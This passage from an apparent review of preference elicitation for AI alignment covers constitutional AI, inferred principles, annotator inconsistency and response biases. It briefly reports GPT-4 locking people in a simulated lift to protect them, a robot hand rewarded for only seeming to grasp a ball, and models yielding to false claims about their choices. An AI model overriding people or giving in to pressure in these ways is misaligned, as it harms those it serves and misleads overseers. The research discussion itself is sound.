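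Dropping the list makes the learner depend on what the language model happens to propose, as in Chari and Pattanaik's number game. Besides information gain and random questions, they tested a positive test strategy, in which the learner asks only about numbers that its current best rule says should fit. The table shows how many questions each strategy needed, with a limit of 50:

| Hidden rule | Information gain | Positive tests | Random |
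|---|---|---|---|
| Square numbers | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Powers of 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiples of 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Odd numbers | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 8 | not found | 13 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 14 | 35 | 21 |
| Even numbers below 30 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| Remainder of 5 when divided by 9 | 31 | not found | 41 |
| Digits add up to less than 8 | 43 | not found | not found |

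Positive tests beat information gain on all four of the simplest rules. Chari and Pattanaik argue that this is because positive tests seldom eliminate most of the candidates at once, so the learner rarely has to ask the language model for replacements that fit a difficult set of answers. But random questions did at least as well as positive tests on those four rules, so the results show a weakness of information gain more than a strength of positive tests. The table also gives only one count for each rule and strategy, so differences of one or two questions may be due to chance.

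The learner's scoring probably contributed to the slow run on "multiples of 4". It favours narrow rules because each yes divides a rule's score by the number of cases the rule covers. Between 0 and 100 there are 26 multiples of 4 and seven powers of 2. The learner asked about 64 and then 32, which fit both rules, and the two yeses raised the score of "powers of 2" about 14-fold relative to "multiples of 4". This scoring makes sense if a teacher picks examples at random from those that fit her rule. But the learner had picked these numbers itself, and the answers would have been yes under either rule, so they gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

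In the run with positive tests, the learner's first best rule was "powers of 2". It tested 1, which is a power of 2 but not a multiple of 4, and the answer was no, which eliminated the rule.

Whether a positive test can expose a mistake depends on how the proposed rule is wrong. Suppose a person wants warnings on medicines and investments only. If the learner guesses "warn on every topic", a positive test about electrical repairs gets a no. If it guesses "warn on medicines only", every positive test is about medicines and gets a yes. The learner can discover that this rule is too narrow only by asking about something outside it. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out this distinction, which the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha drew in 1987.

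People often miss rules that are broader than their first guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1960 experiment by Peter Wason in which 29 people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. The rule was "any three increasing numbers". Only six people got it right on their first announcement. For every triple that fitted their current guess, those six had proposed 1.79 that broke it, while the others had proposed 0.24.

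Language models also tend to use positive tests, which check examples they expect to fit their current guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues had 12 models look for a broad category, such as animals, starting from three examples of a narrower one, such as vertebrates. The models succeeded between 12% and 75% of the time, and those that relied more on positive tests did worse. GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of them, used positive tests 27% of the time, while models that did not reason before answering used them 66% to 82% of the time. The task favoured negative tests by design, because the hidden category was always broader than the examples suggested.

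A user's tastes are often broader than her first answer. Mixtral's questions about post-apocalyptic fiction could not have uncovered an interest in running. To avoid such gaps, GATE instructs the model to ask about aspects it has not yet covered.

More specific instructions may work better. Jhaveri and colleagues told models either to propose a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, or to look for two complementary rules at once. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, these instructions raised the average share of hidden rules found from 42% to 56%. However, a program gave exact answers in these puzzles, and most of the models are now old. Chari and Pattanaik suggest, but have not tested, that a learner could begin with positive tests and switch to more informative questions when it stops making progress, when answers contradict its rule, or when the rule seems to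 have several parts.

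## Principles for a constitution: approved by people or inferred from their choices

Most of the learners described so far try to find out what one person wants. A company that trains a public chatbot needs rules that many people can accept, and some companies write these down as a constitution. They can ask people to vote on proposed principles, which amounts to a long series of confirmation questions. Or they can ask people to compare answers, as in ordinary labelling, and have a program infer principles that would explain their choices.

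*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer trains a model on such a list of principles, using a method from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The model answers harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer against one principle drawn at random, and the model revises the answer. After training on the revised answers, the model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle. These choices replace human comparisons in reinforcement learning. Because the judge uses one principle at a time, an idea that appears on the list three times in different words has three times the influence of one that appears once.

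### A constitution by vote

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to write a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 adults took part, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements.

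To choose among them, a program sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A makes up 65% of participants and group B the rest. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. A statement that 98% of group A and 65% of group B support also has 86% support overall, but it scores only 0.64. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the second statement would have been excluded.

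*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The product lets a large minority block a principle, but people with an unusual view can't do so if they are too few to form their own group.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution.

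The votes carried limited information because people mostly agreed. On the median statement, if nobody had passed, about 87.5% of the votes would have been on the same side, so one more vote would carry 0.54 bits of information. Some of those who agreed may also have been endorsing an abstract principle they had never considered. Participants saw no examples of how a model would behave under a principle, and Huang and colleagues write that such examples could have helped. The model was also left to settle trade-offs, and the public's proposals conflicted. For example, He and colleagues cite one asking AI to accept all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another opposing the use of diversity, equity and inclusion principles in training.

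### Principles inferred from choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from comparisons that people have already made and look for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to the same choices. Their program works in five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
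2. The program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and replies "first", "second" or "not relevant".
5. The program drops principles that don't help to predict the choices or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few.

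Boecking and colleagues ranked labelling rules by the same surplus of right over wrong labels, but there a person judged the rules.

To test a constitution, researchers give it to a language model and have the model predict choices it has not seen. Modern models already share many human preferences, so a model could score well without the constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in a public dataset and built constitutions from 65 of the reversed pairs. In unseen pairs, the constitutions raised the share of reversed choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with from 27% to 66%. In a larger run with 324 training pairs, agreement rose from 34% to 61%.

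The method can also turn up principles that few people would vote for. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" was relevant to 97% of pairs and matched the visitor's choice in 57% of those. That is nearly 140 more matches than mismatches per 1,000 pairs. A preference for numbered lists matched more often (62%) but was relevant to only 46% of pairs, so its surplus was 112. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to favour long-winded answers, although the same visitors, if asked to vote on principles, would probably say that answers should be concise.

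An inferred principle need not be the reason for anyone's choice. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with the choices, and that several constitutions can explain the same data equally well. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran the method twice on the same conversations, with different language models. The resulting constitutions predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of unseen choices, but one included principles about relationships and staying in character, while the other had principles about cash-flow advice and regular maintenance.

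### Whole constitutions and single principles

Asking people for their reasons removes some of this guesswork. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, describe a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks him to rephrase in English. An annotator preferred the other, which is longer and asks what the two words mean. A program might infer from this choice that people like detail, but the annotator's written reason was that the shorter answer sounded snarky and dismissive.

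Bell and colleagues built a "grounded" constitution of ten principles. Five came from annotators' written reasons for their choices, and five from PRISM, a survey in which people described in their own words how AI should behave. For comparison, they applied the method of Findeis and colleagues to the choices alone, which produced an "inferred" constitution of ten principles.

They then recruited 101 people online. Fifty-one saw both constitutions in full, said which they preferred and rated each on three criteria. The table counts how many favoured each list:

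| Question | Grounded | Inferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Preference for governing AI in the US | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The other 50 people each saw six individual principles, three from each list. On a scale from 1 to 5, their personal agreement averaged 4.43 for the grounded principles and 4.57 for the inferred ones. For governing AI in the US, the averages were 4.39 and 4.44. Neither difference was significant. The largest gap on any criterion was in fairness, where the inferred principles scored higher.

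The content of the lists may explain why. All ten principles in the inferred constitution concern clarity, detail, tone or helpfulness. Few people would object to examples such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer", "Provide detailed informative content about the topic" and "Directly answers the user's specific request", but the grounded constitution also covers bias and false or harmful information. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the grounded constitution. Factual accuracy was the most common reason people gave for choosing between the lists, yet it ranked only tenth out of 20 when people rated principles individually.

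A person who judges principles one at a time cannot report that the list repeats one four times or leaves out safety. The same is true of the lists of requirements in *RepoMAS*. Approving principles one at a time is therefore a reasonable way to reject bad ones but a poor way to choose a constitution. To choose one, people need to see the whole list, compare it with another and be able to add what is missing.

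Each principle in the study got only about 15 ratings, and the averages were above 4.3, which left little room for differences to show. A forced choice between two lists can also turn a slight preference into a clear majority. The grounded constitution drew on survey answers that the inferred one lacked, so the study cannot show how much of the grounded constitution's advantage came from the annotators' reasons.

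The difference between the lists carried over to behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on each constitution and gave both models 100 requests designed to provoke harmful answers. By the researchers' count, 37% of the answers from the model trained on the inferred constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% from the other model. People who saw the inferred principles one at a time had rated them 4.57 out of 5 on average.

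### Why a constitution is not yet a decision rule

Even a list that everyone has approved leaves open what to do when its principles conflict. Suppose a constitution asks for answers that are detailed and friendly, and that refer people to a professional when their health is at stake. A user asks about sleeping pills. Answer A is detailed and friendly, while answer B is brief and dry but tells the user to ask a pharmacist. If each principle gets one vote, A wins by two to one. If the most reliable principle overrides the others, and that is the one about professionals, B wins. A language model that reads the whole list may pick either, depending on how it weighs the principles.

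Clifford and colleagues measured how often this matters. They inferred constitutions from three sets of human choices with six language models, and then applied each constitution in different ways. They also tested a version in which a language model had rewritten weak principles after seeing cases where they succeeded and failed:

| Average over 18 combinations of model and dataset | Original principles | Rewritten principles |
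|---|---|---|
| Language model and majority vote reach the same verdict | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Language model's verdict matches the human choice | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote's verdict matches the human choice | 60.7% | 64.6% |

Two procedures that chose at random between two options would agree half the time, so 73.4% agreement is not high. With the original principles, the language model also predicted people's choices better than the majority vote did. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the model was filling gaps in the list of principles with its own background preferences. If so, part of its success is not evidence that the constitution is right.

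Models can also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both treated a principle as relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time, and rewriting the principles barely changed this (73.0%). Some of the disagreement is noise, since a model that judged the same pairs twice gave the same judgement only 80.5% of the time. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowered the average. It agreed with the others on 65% to 67% of cases, while the other five models agreed with one another on 69% to 80%.

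People can also interpret the same principle differently. He and colleagues give the example of "minimize harm", which one reader may apply only to physical injury and another to distress as well. Suppose both voted for it, and a user tells the chatbot he is tired and can't concentrate. The first reader would want an answer that lists the serious illnesses this could indicate and urges him to see a doctor today. The second would want a calm answer that leaves the illnesses out. Each would reject the other's answer, even though a count of their votes would show complete agreement.

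He and colleagues also gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift, along with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, a set of rules from science fiction. Passengers had mentioned a strict lockdown during a deadly epidemic, and a couple who seemed not to know about it asked for the lobby. The model locked the couple in to keep them safe, and released them only after the researchers told it that some time had passed. It was applying the law that forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The public constitution of 2023 contains a principle adapted from that law, but the people who voted for it probably did not expect it to be used to justify locking people in.

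### Measuring conflicts between principles

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) borrow the legal term "discretion" for the freedom that principles leave to whoever picks the better answer. They measured it with the 21 statements that had opened the vote in 2023 and two public datasets of human choices between chatbot answers, one from Anthropic and the other called PKU-SafeRLHF. They had GPT-4o label which answer in each pair, if either, each statement favoured. At least two statements conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, the statements that applied all favoured the same answer, or none applied.

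In one of these pairs, a user wants to convince a friend that atheism is right. One answer invites the user to think about how belief in God can be good for the friend, which fits "balance both sides" and "avoid harm". The other asks how the user wants to persuade the friend, which fits "be helpful" and "be obedient". The annotator chose the first answer.

A single choice like this reveals little, but over many conflicts a program can count how often one principle wins against another. Buyl and colleagues then use the Bradley-Terry formula, with principles in place of answers, to give each principle a weight. If "avoid harm" wins 73% of its conflicts with "be helpful", its weight is 1 higher than that of "be helpful". If "be helpful" also wins 73% of its conflicts with "be obedient", the formula predicts that "avoid harm" will beat "be obedient" 88% of the time.

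In Anthropic's data, the annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" ranked near the bottom. No principle took priority in every conflict. The ranking partly reflects the task, since annotators in this part of the data were choosing the more harmless answer. Still, a vote on separate principles cannot produce such a ranking, and a developer could ask voters whether they agree with it.

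The measure also shows whether training passes on the annotators' ranking. On a scale from 0% (the same ranking as the annotators') to 100% (the reverse), two reward models trained on Anthropic's data scored 14% and 21%. The chatbots trained with those reward models scored 71% and 44%, no closer to the annotators than before that training, when they scored 69% and 39%.

When all the relevant principles favoured the same answer, annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the PKU data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that the principles people write down can differ significantly from the ones they enforce. But the annotators were not working from these 21 principles, so they had no text to misread. Some of the disagreement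 may also come from GPT-4o, because the researchers took its reading of each principle as correct. Given how often models disagree about what a principle favours, 28.9% is better read as an upper limit on human arbitrariness than as an estimate.

### Showing a rule together with the cases it decides

If approving a principle leaves open how it applies, a developer can show people the principle along with some cases and the verdict it gives on each. Courts also use cases to work out how a law applies. He and colleagues point out that judges must follow earlier rulings, which limits how they can read a law, and that legislatures leave records of what they meant. A chatbot's constitution usually has no binding rulings or records of this kind.

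The closest experimental evidence comes from language models. When Clifford and colleagues' program showed a model where a principle had failed, the model often added an exception. One rewritten principle asks for specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The rise in agreement from 73.4% to 78.4% shows that the rewritten lists left less to the procedure that applied them. Using 5,000 real conversations, He and colleagues tested two other remedies. They revised ambiguous rules, and they added instructions for interpreting the rules, modelled on those that judges use. Each remedy significantly reduced disagreement among a panel of interpreters.

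Interpreters can agree with each other on a meaning that differs from the one people voted for. If the panel takes "harm" in "minimize harm" to mean only physical injury, its readings will be consistent, but voters who also had distress in mind will get a rule they did not approve. Only the voters can correct this, and to do so they need to see a case where the two readings give different answers.

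Random cases may not include one on which the two readings differ. If the readings differ on about 27% of pairs, as the language model and the majority vote did, five random cases have a 79% chance of including at least one where they differ. If they differ on 1% of pairs, the chance is 5%. A program should therefore search for cases that separate the readings, as Roy and Huang's learner does with formulas. Pairs on which principles conflict are a good place to look. If the two readings are equally likely and people answer truthfully, one case that separates them gives 1 bit of information, about twice as much as another vote on the median statement in 2023.

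The order of the questions also matters. Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment tended to approve rules whether or not they were valid, and people who see a rule's choice before making their own may just accept it. People should first choose between the two answers, then see which one the rule would choose, and then decide whether to keep, change or reject the rule.

The amount of work seems manageable. Three cases for each of the 95 ideas would make 285 cases, and the 38,252 votes of 2023 would have provided about 134 judgments per case. Cases take longer to read than principles, though. In Boecking and colleagues' study, labelling a film review took about four times as long as judging a rule, and at that ratio the same amount of time would yield about 33 judgments per case. A developer could also check every new judge model against people's decisions on these cases.

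Sometimes a principle with 90% approval will divide its supporters 60 to 40 when they apply it to cases. The developer then has to choose a side, write separate rules for different users or drop the principle. Whoever selects the cases has some power over which divisions are found. None of these studies has tried the procedure with voters. The procedure also cannot identify a principle that is missing from the list. For the reasons Flanigan and Si give, single cases cannot test a rule about how a chatbot treats many people.

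## When an answer does not report a preference

Counting votes on principles, or choices between chatbot answers, makes sense only if each answer reports something the person wants. Survey researchers have questioned this assumption since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost random answers. They seemed to have no opinion on the issue but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people also do this when they supply training data for AI.

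### Four kinds of answer

They sort answers into four kinds. The examples come from PRISM, whose participants also scored chatbots' replies out of 100. In each example, one person gave the same reply different scores on different occasions:

| Kind of answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
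| Constructed preference: she makes up her mind on the spot, from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question |
| Measurement artifact: she misreads the task or pays no attention | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, sometimes not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

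A constructed preference still carries some information. People can reasonably find the reply about Kanye West balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone prefers one answer in 75% of contexts, a developer can train on that as a weak preference.

One proposal for telling the four kinds apart is to test whether a person's answer stays the same when they see the item again later, when the wording changes, when the two options swap places, and when a different item raises the same value. These tests cannot detect when people understand the question differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test, and so will someone who always takes it to mean "comforting".

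### What the two datasets show

In PRISM, the researchers found 136 cases in which one person had scored similar items at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of these had the same prompt and the same reply, and people can reasonably score different replies differently. In 44 of those 65, the chatbot was also the same. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

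All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or plain facts. This is partly because the researchers judged from the content whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none was a non-attitude, so the data give little support to the researchers' larger worry that people often lack preferences on the questions that matter most for alignment. The researchers also looked only at inconsistent answers, so they could not estimate how common non-attitudes are.

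The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words. In 71% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that any difference in wording might matter to someone, and that a single researcher decided how the requests in each pair should compare.

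Their best-known result uses a different measure. Language models sorted the 150 requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each person, the researchers compared how much her ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of her ratings. They counted people whose ratings varied relatively little within themes as consistent.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated the requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points, though the paper describes the full gap as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

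The paper also reports that filtering changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers drew panels of five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict differed on 17 of the 150 requests when the panels came from the consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% figure combines the two, so filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts. The study did not test panels from a randomly chosen half, which would probably change some verdicts too, since borderline requests often divide a panel of five.

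The measure can also score good judgment as inconsistency. Suppose one person rates a general question about phishing 10 and a request to write a phishing email 90, while another rates both 80. The first person gets a lower consistency score, although she drew a sensible distinction. Some annotators with high consistency scores may simply judge requests by topic, which could also explain why they rate more requests as harmful.

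Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model. Filtering would not be neutral, because it would remove the more permissive annotators. Li, Mire and colleagues treat disagreement as information about people's values, and they found that education, politics and experience of online abuse all helped to predict ratings. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise cites research on how disagreement can reflect different values or different readings of a question. Ghafouri and colleagues argue, however, that a developer must first know whether a preference exists.

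An alternative to filtering is to estimate each annotator's reliability during training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this improved alignment on two datasets, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. One dataset did not identify its annotators, so the researchers used the position of each annotation instead. Ghafouri and colleagues object to such methods in general, because a single noise model treats an answer that reflects no preference the same as one that depends on the wording.

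Averaging many people's judgments can cancel individual errors, but the average can be stable even when individual judgments are not. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, researchers repeatedly split their human judgments into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves had a reliability of about 0.97. However, if two people's judgments correlate at only 0.25, the averages of two groups of 100 people will still correlate at 0.97. A bias everyone shares, such as a liking for long answers, would also appear in both halves.

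### Agreeing with whatever is asked

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with an assertion regardless of its content, so "Is the weather good?" can get a different response from "Is the weather good or bad?" One possible explanation is politeness towards someone who seems to have authority. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is about 10%.

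Suppose this means that a tenth of people say yes to everything. If a share q of the others want a rule, the share who say yes is

0.1 + 0.9q

Suppose a tenth of respondents agree with whatever a survey asks, and 60% of the others want a warning on every medical answer. If the survey proposes that rule, 64% of all respondents will approve it. If it instead asks whether some medical answers should go without a warning, the 40% of the others who oppose the rule will say yes, along with the tenth who always do, for a total of 46% of all respondents. The two totals add up to 110%, and the excess over 100% is the share of people who agree with everything. This assumes that everyone else has a view and that the questions are exact opposites.

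Acquiescence has less effect on popular rules. If 10% of respondents agree automatically and 85% approve a rule, its support among the other respondents is 83%. If 55% approve, support among the others is only 50%, so an apparent majority could be an even split. This calculation does not remove votes from people who have never thought about the rule.

In the warning example, proposing the rule was better than asking for a label up to a false-yes rate of about 37%, so a rate of 10% would be tolerable for a learner questioning one person. But acquiescence is only one source of false yeses.

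"Which answer is better?" gives people nothing to agree with, so acquiescence does not favour either option. Balanced comparisons have this advantage, but not all label questions do. "Is this answer acceptable?" also prompts people to say yes, and those who agree too readily will make a chatbot's answers look better than they are.

### Biases in comparisons

Changing the form of the question replaces one bias with another. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) expected different ways of asking to interact differently with human biases, and argued that only experiments with people could show how.

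When people compare options, position can affect which one they choose. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Designers can deal with position bias by shuffling the order of the answers. Suppose 10% of annotators always pick the answer on the left, and 70% of the others prefer answer A. A will win 73% of the time on the left and 63% on the right. With a random order it wins 68%, so the bias slightly weakens the measured preference but does not favour either answer. Designers can't do this with a confirmation question, because it has no order to shuffle.

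Shuffling the answers does not help if the bias concerns the answers themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several such biases, including that longer answers look more helpful and that people prefer fluent answers even when they are wrong. It suggests controlling for length and using fact-checking or expert annotators. Annotators' standards can also drift as they work, and periodic checks against fixed examples can reveal this.

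People may also fail to notice when a choice attributed to them is not the one they made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as their choice. People did not object in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

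Nobody swaps the answers on an ordinary annotation platform, so the recorded choices would still be the ones people made. The experiment gives more reason to doubt people's explanations than their choices. This matters for Bell and colleagues, who built principles from annotators' written reasons, and for Flanigan and Si, who want a learner to ask why someone made a choice. It may also matter when a learner asks a person to confirm a summary of her answers. If people don't notice that a whole answer has been replaced, they may also miss a statement in the summary that they never made.

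### What the person believes the system did

An annotator can have a clear preference and still give a misleading label because she is wrong about what she is judging. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded it when it was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked as if it had grasped the ball.

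Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical account of the problem. They assume that a person values certain features of behaviour and adds up the values of the features she believes are present. Her score is therefore

score = sum over features of (believed strength × value)

What the developer wants to know is the same sum with the true strengths. One of their examples concerns a reviewer of computer code who overlooks a security flaw. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, in which she values working code at 3, simplicity at 1 and a security flaw at −5:

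| Program | What it contains | What she sees | Her score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 3 | 3 |
| B | Works, simple | Works, simple | 4 | 4 |
| C | Works, hidden flaw | Works | 3 | −2 |
| D | Works, obvious flaw | Works, flaw | −2 | −2 |

Suppose the learner sees her scores for A, B and C. If it assumes that she noticed everything, it will compare A with C and conclude that she does not penalise security flaws. If it knows that she missed the flaw, it will conclude that her scores give no evidence of how she values flaws, since they fit any value, even a positive one. Adding program D resolves this, because she saw that flaw and took off 5 points.

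Lang and Forré prove that the learner can work out the true value of every possible behaviour if the person's beliefs about the examples cover enough combinations of features. In the table, the learner needs at least one flaw that she noticed. It also needs her beliefs about each program, including C. Without them, two programs with the same features would have scores of 3 and −2, and she would look inconsistent although her values had not changed. They suggest using large AI models to represent people's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

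Asking the reviewer about program C again would not help if she overlooked the flaw a second time. The rule question "Should we reject code with security flaws?" would reveal her preference at once, because she can answer it without finding a flaw. Confirmation questions therefore have an advantage when people care about something they cannot easily see. Someone else, or a testing program, still has to find the flaws when the developer applies the rule.

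### Simulated respondents agree differently

When researchers replace people with language models, they replace people's biases with the models' own. Braun tested whether five models, including GPT-4o, tended to agree with statements in nine sets of questions about legal texts. He first asked them to choose between two options, then rephrased the choice as a yes-or-no question such as "Is this clause valid?"

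In English, all five models rejected statements more often when they had to say yes or no. GPT-4o rejected the statement 37% of the time when it chose between two options, and 63% of the time when it had to say yes or no. Across the five models, rejections rose by 31% to 203%. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

He concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, because four of the five also said "no" more often when he asked "Do you disagree?" But this conclusion depends on the comparison, since "no" to that question means accepting the statement. GPT-4o said "no" 1,476 times, more than the 1,265 times it had rejected the statement in the neutral version but fewer than the 2,129 times it had accepted it. In English, the other models also said "no" less often than their neutral answers would imply. The models may therefore have leaned towards rejecting the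 statement, not towards a particular word.

On either reading, simulated respondents like these would approve too few rules, while people approve too many. An experiment that used them would therefore underestimate how often people say yes to rules that don't match their preferences, and would make confirmation questions look safer than they are.

Models can also agree too readily. Wu asked 15 models to judge pairs of answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Unlike the human participants, the models could look back at their earlier replies. When those replies gave only a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a separate test, Wu correctly stated each model's choice but pressed it to change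 its mind, and the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

The models in both studies are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The results still show that a simulated respondent can reject too much under one wording and agree too much under another. Bose and colleagues' simulated users similarly agreed with things the questioner had invented. Before relying on a simulated respondent, researchers should compare its answers with people's answers to the same wording, including rules that the people are known to reject.

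### Matching a check to each failure

A developer cannot rely on a reward model's accuracy to reveal bad labels. Wu trained reward models after randomly reversing some of the labels in a public dataset. With 10% reversed, the accuracy of the smaller model fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers had halved once about 16% of labels were wrong for that model, and about 33% for a larger one. The checks therefore have to be part of the questioning:

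| Possible failure | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The person has no preference | Repeat some items later | Mistakes that she makes every time |
| The wording decides the answer | Ask the same thing in other words | Rewordings that change the meaning |
| She agrees with any rule | Ask about the opposite rule, and include false rules | False rules that are too easy to spot |
| She favours a position | Swap the order of the answers | A preference for length or fluency |
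| She feels unable to judge | Offer an "unsure" option | People who use it to save effort |
| She misjudges what the system did | Ask what she thinks happened, or show test results | Problems that the tests do not cover |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and giving each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, the repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random. If each item offers two options and the developer requires at least 15 of the 20 answers to match, someone who answers at random will pass 2% of the time, while someone who repeats her choices 85% of the time will pass 93% of the time.

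The threshold should depend on how close the choices are. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same answers again after three days. They were often inconsistent on choices they had originally marked "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on those marked "much better". That makes the test more reliable, but leaves out close calls where people may still have weak but real preferences. A developer could instead give weak choices less weight. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open research question in *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda.

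Repeating a question with the answers in reverse order can also test for position bias. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. They also rated pairs of identical answers, and 46 of these 48 ratings were the maximum. This shows that the annotators were paying attention, but not that they had stable views about harder pairs.

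Reversing the wording of a statement can change its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues call "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" logically equivalent, but a chatbot that keeps quiet about an unwelcome fact might break only the first rule. Concrete rules are easier to reverse. Someone who says that every medical answer needs a warning, and also that some do not, has contradicted herself. The learner can then show her a medical answer and ask her to label it.

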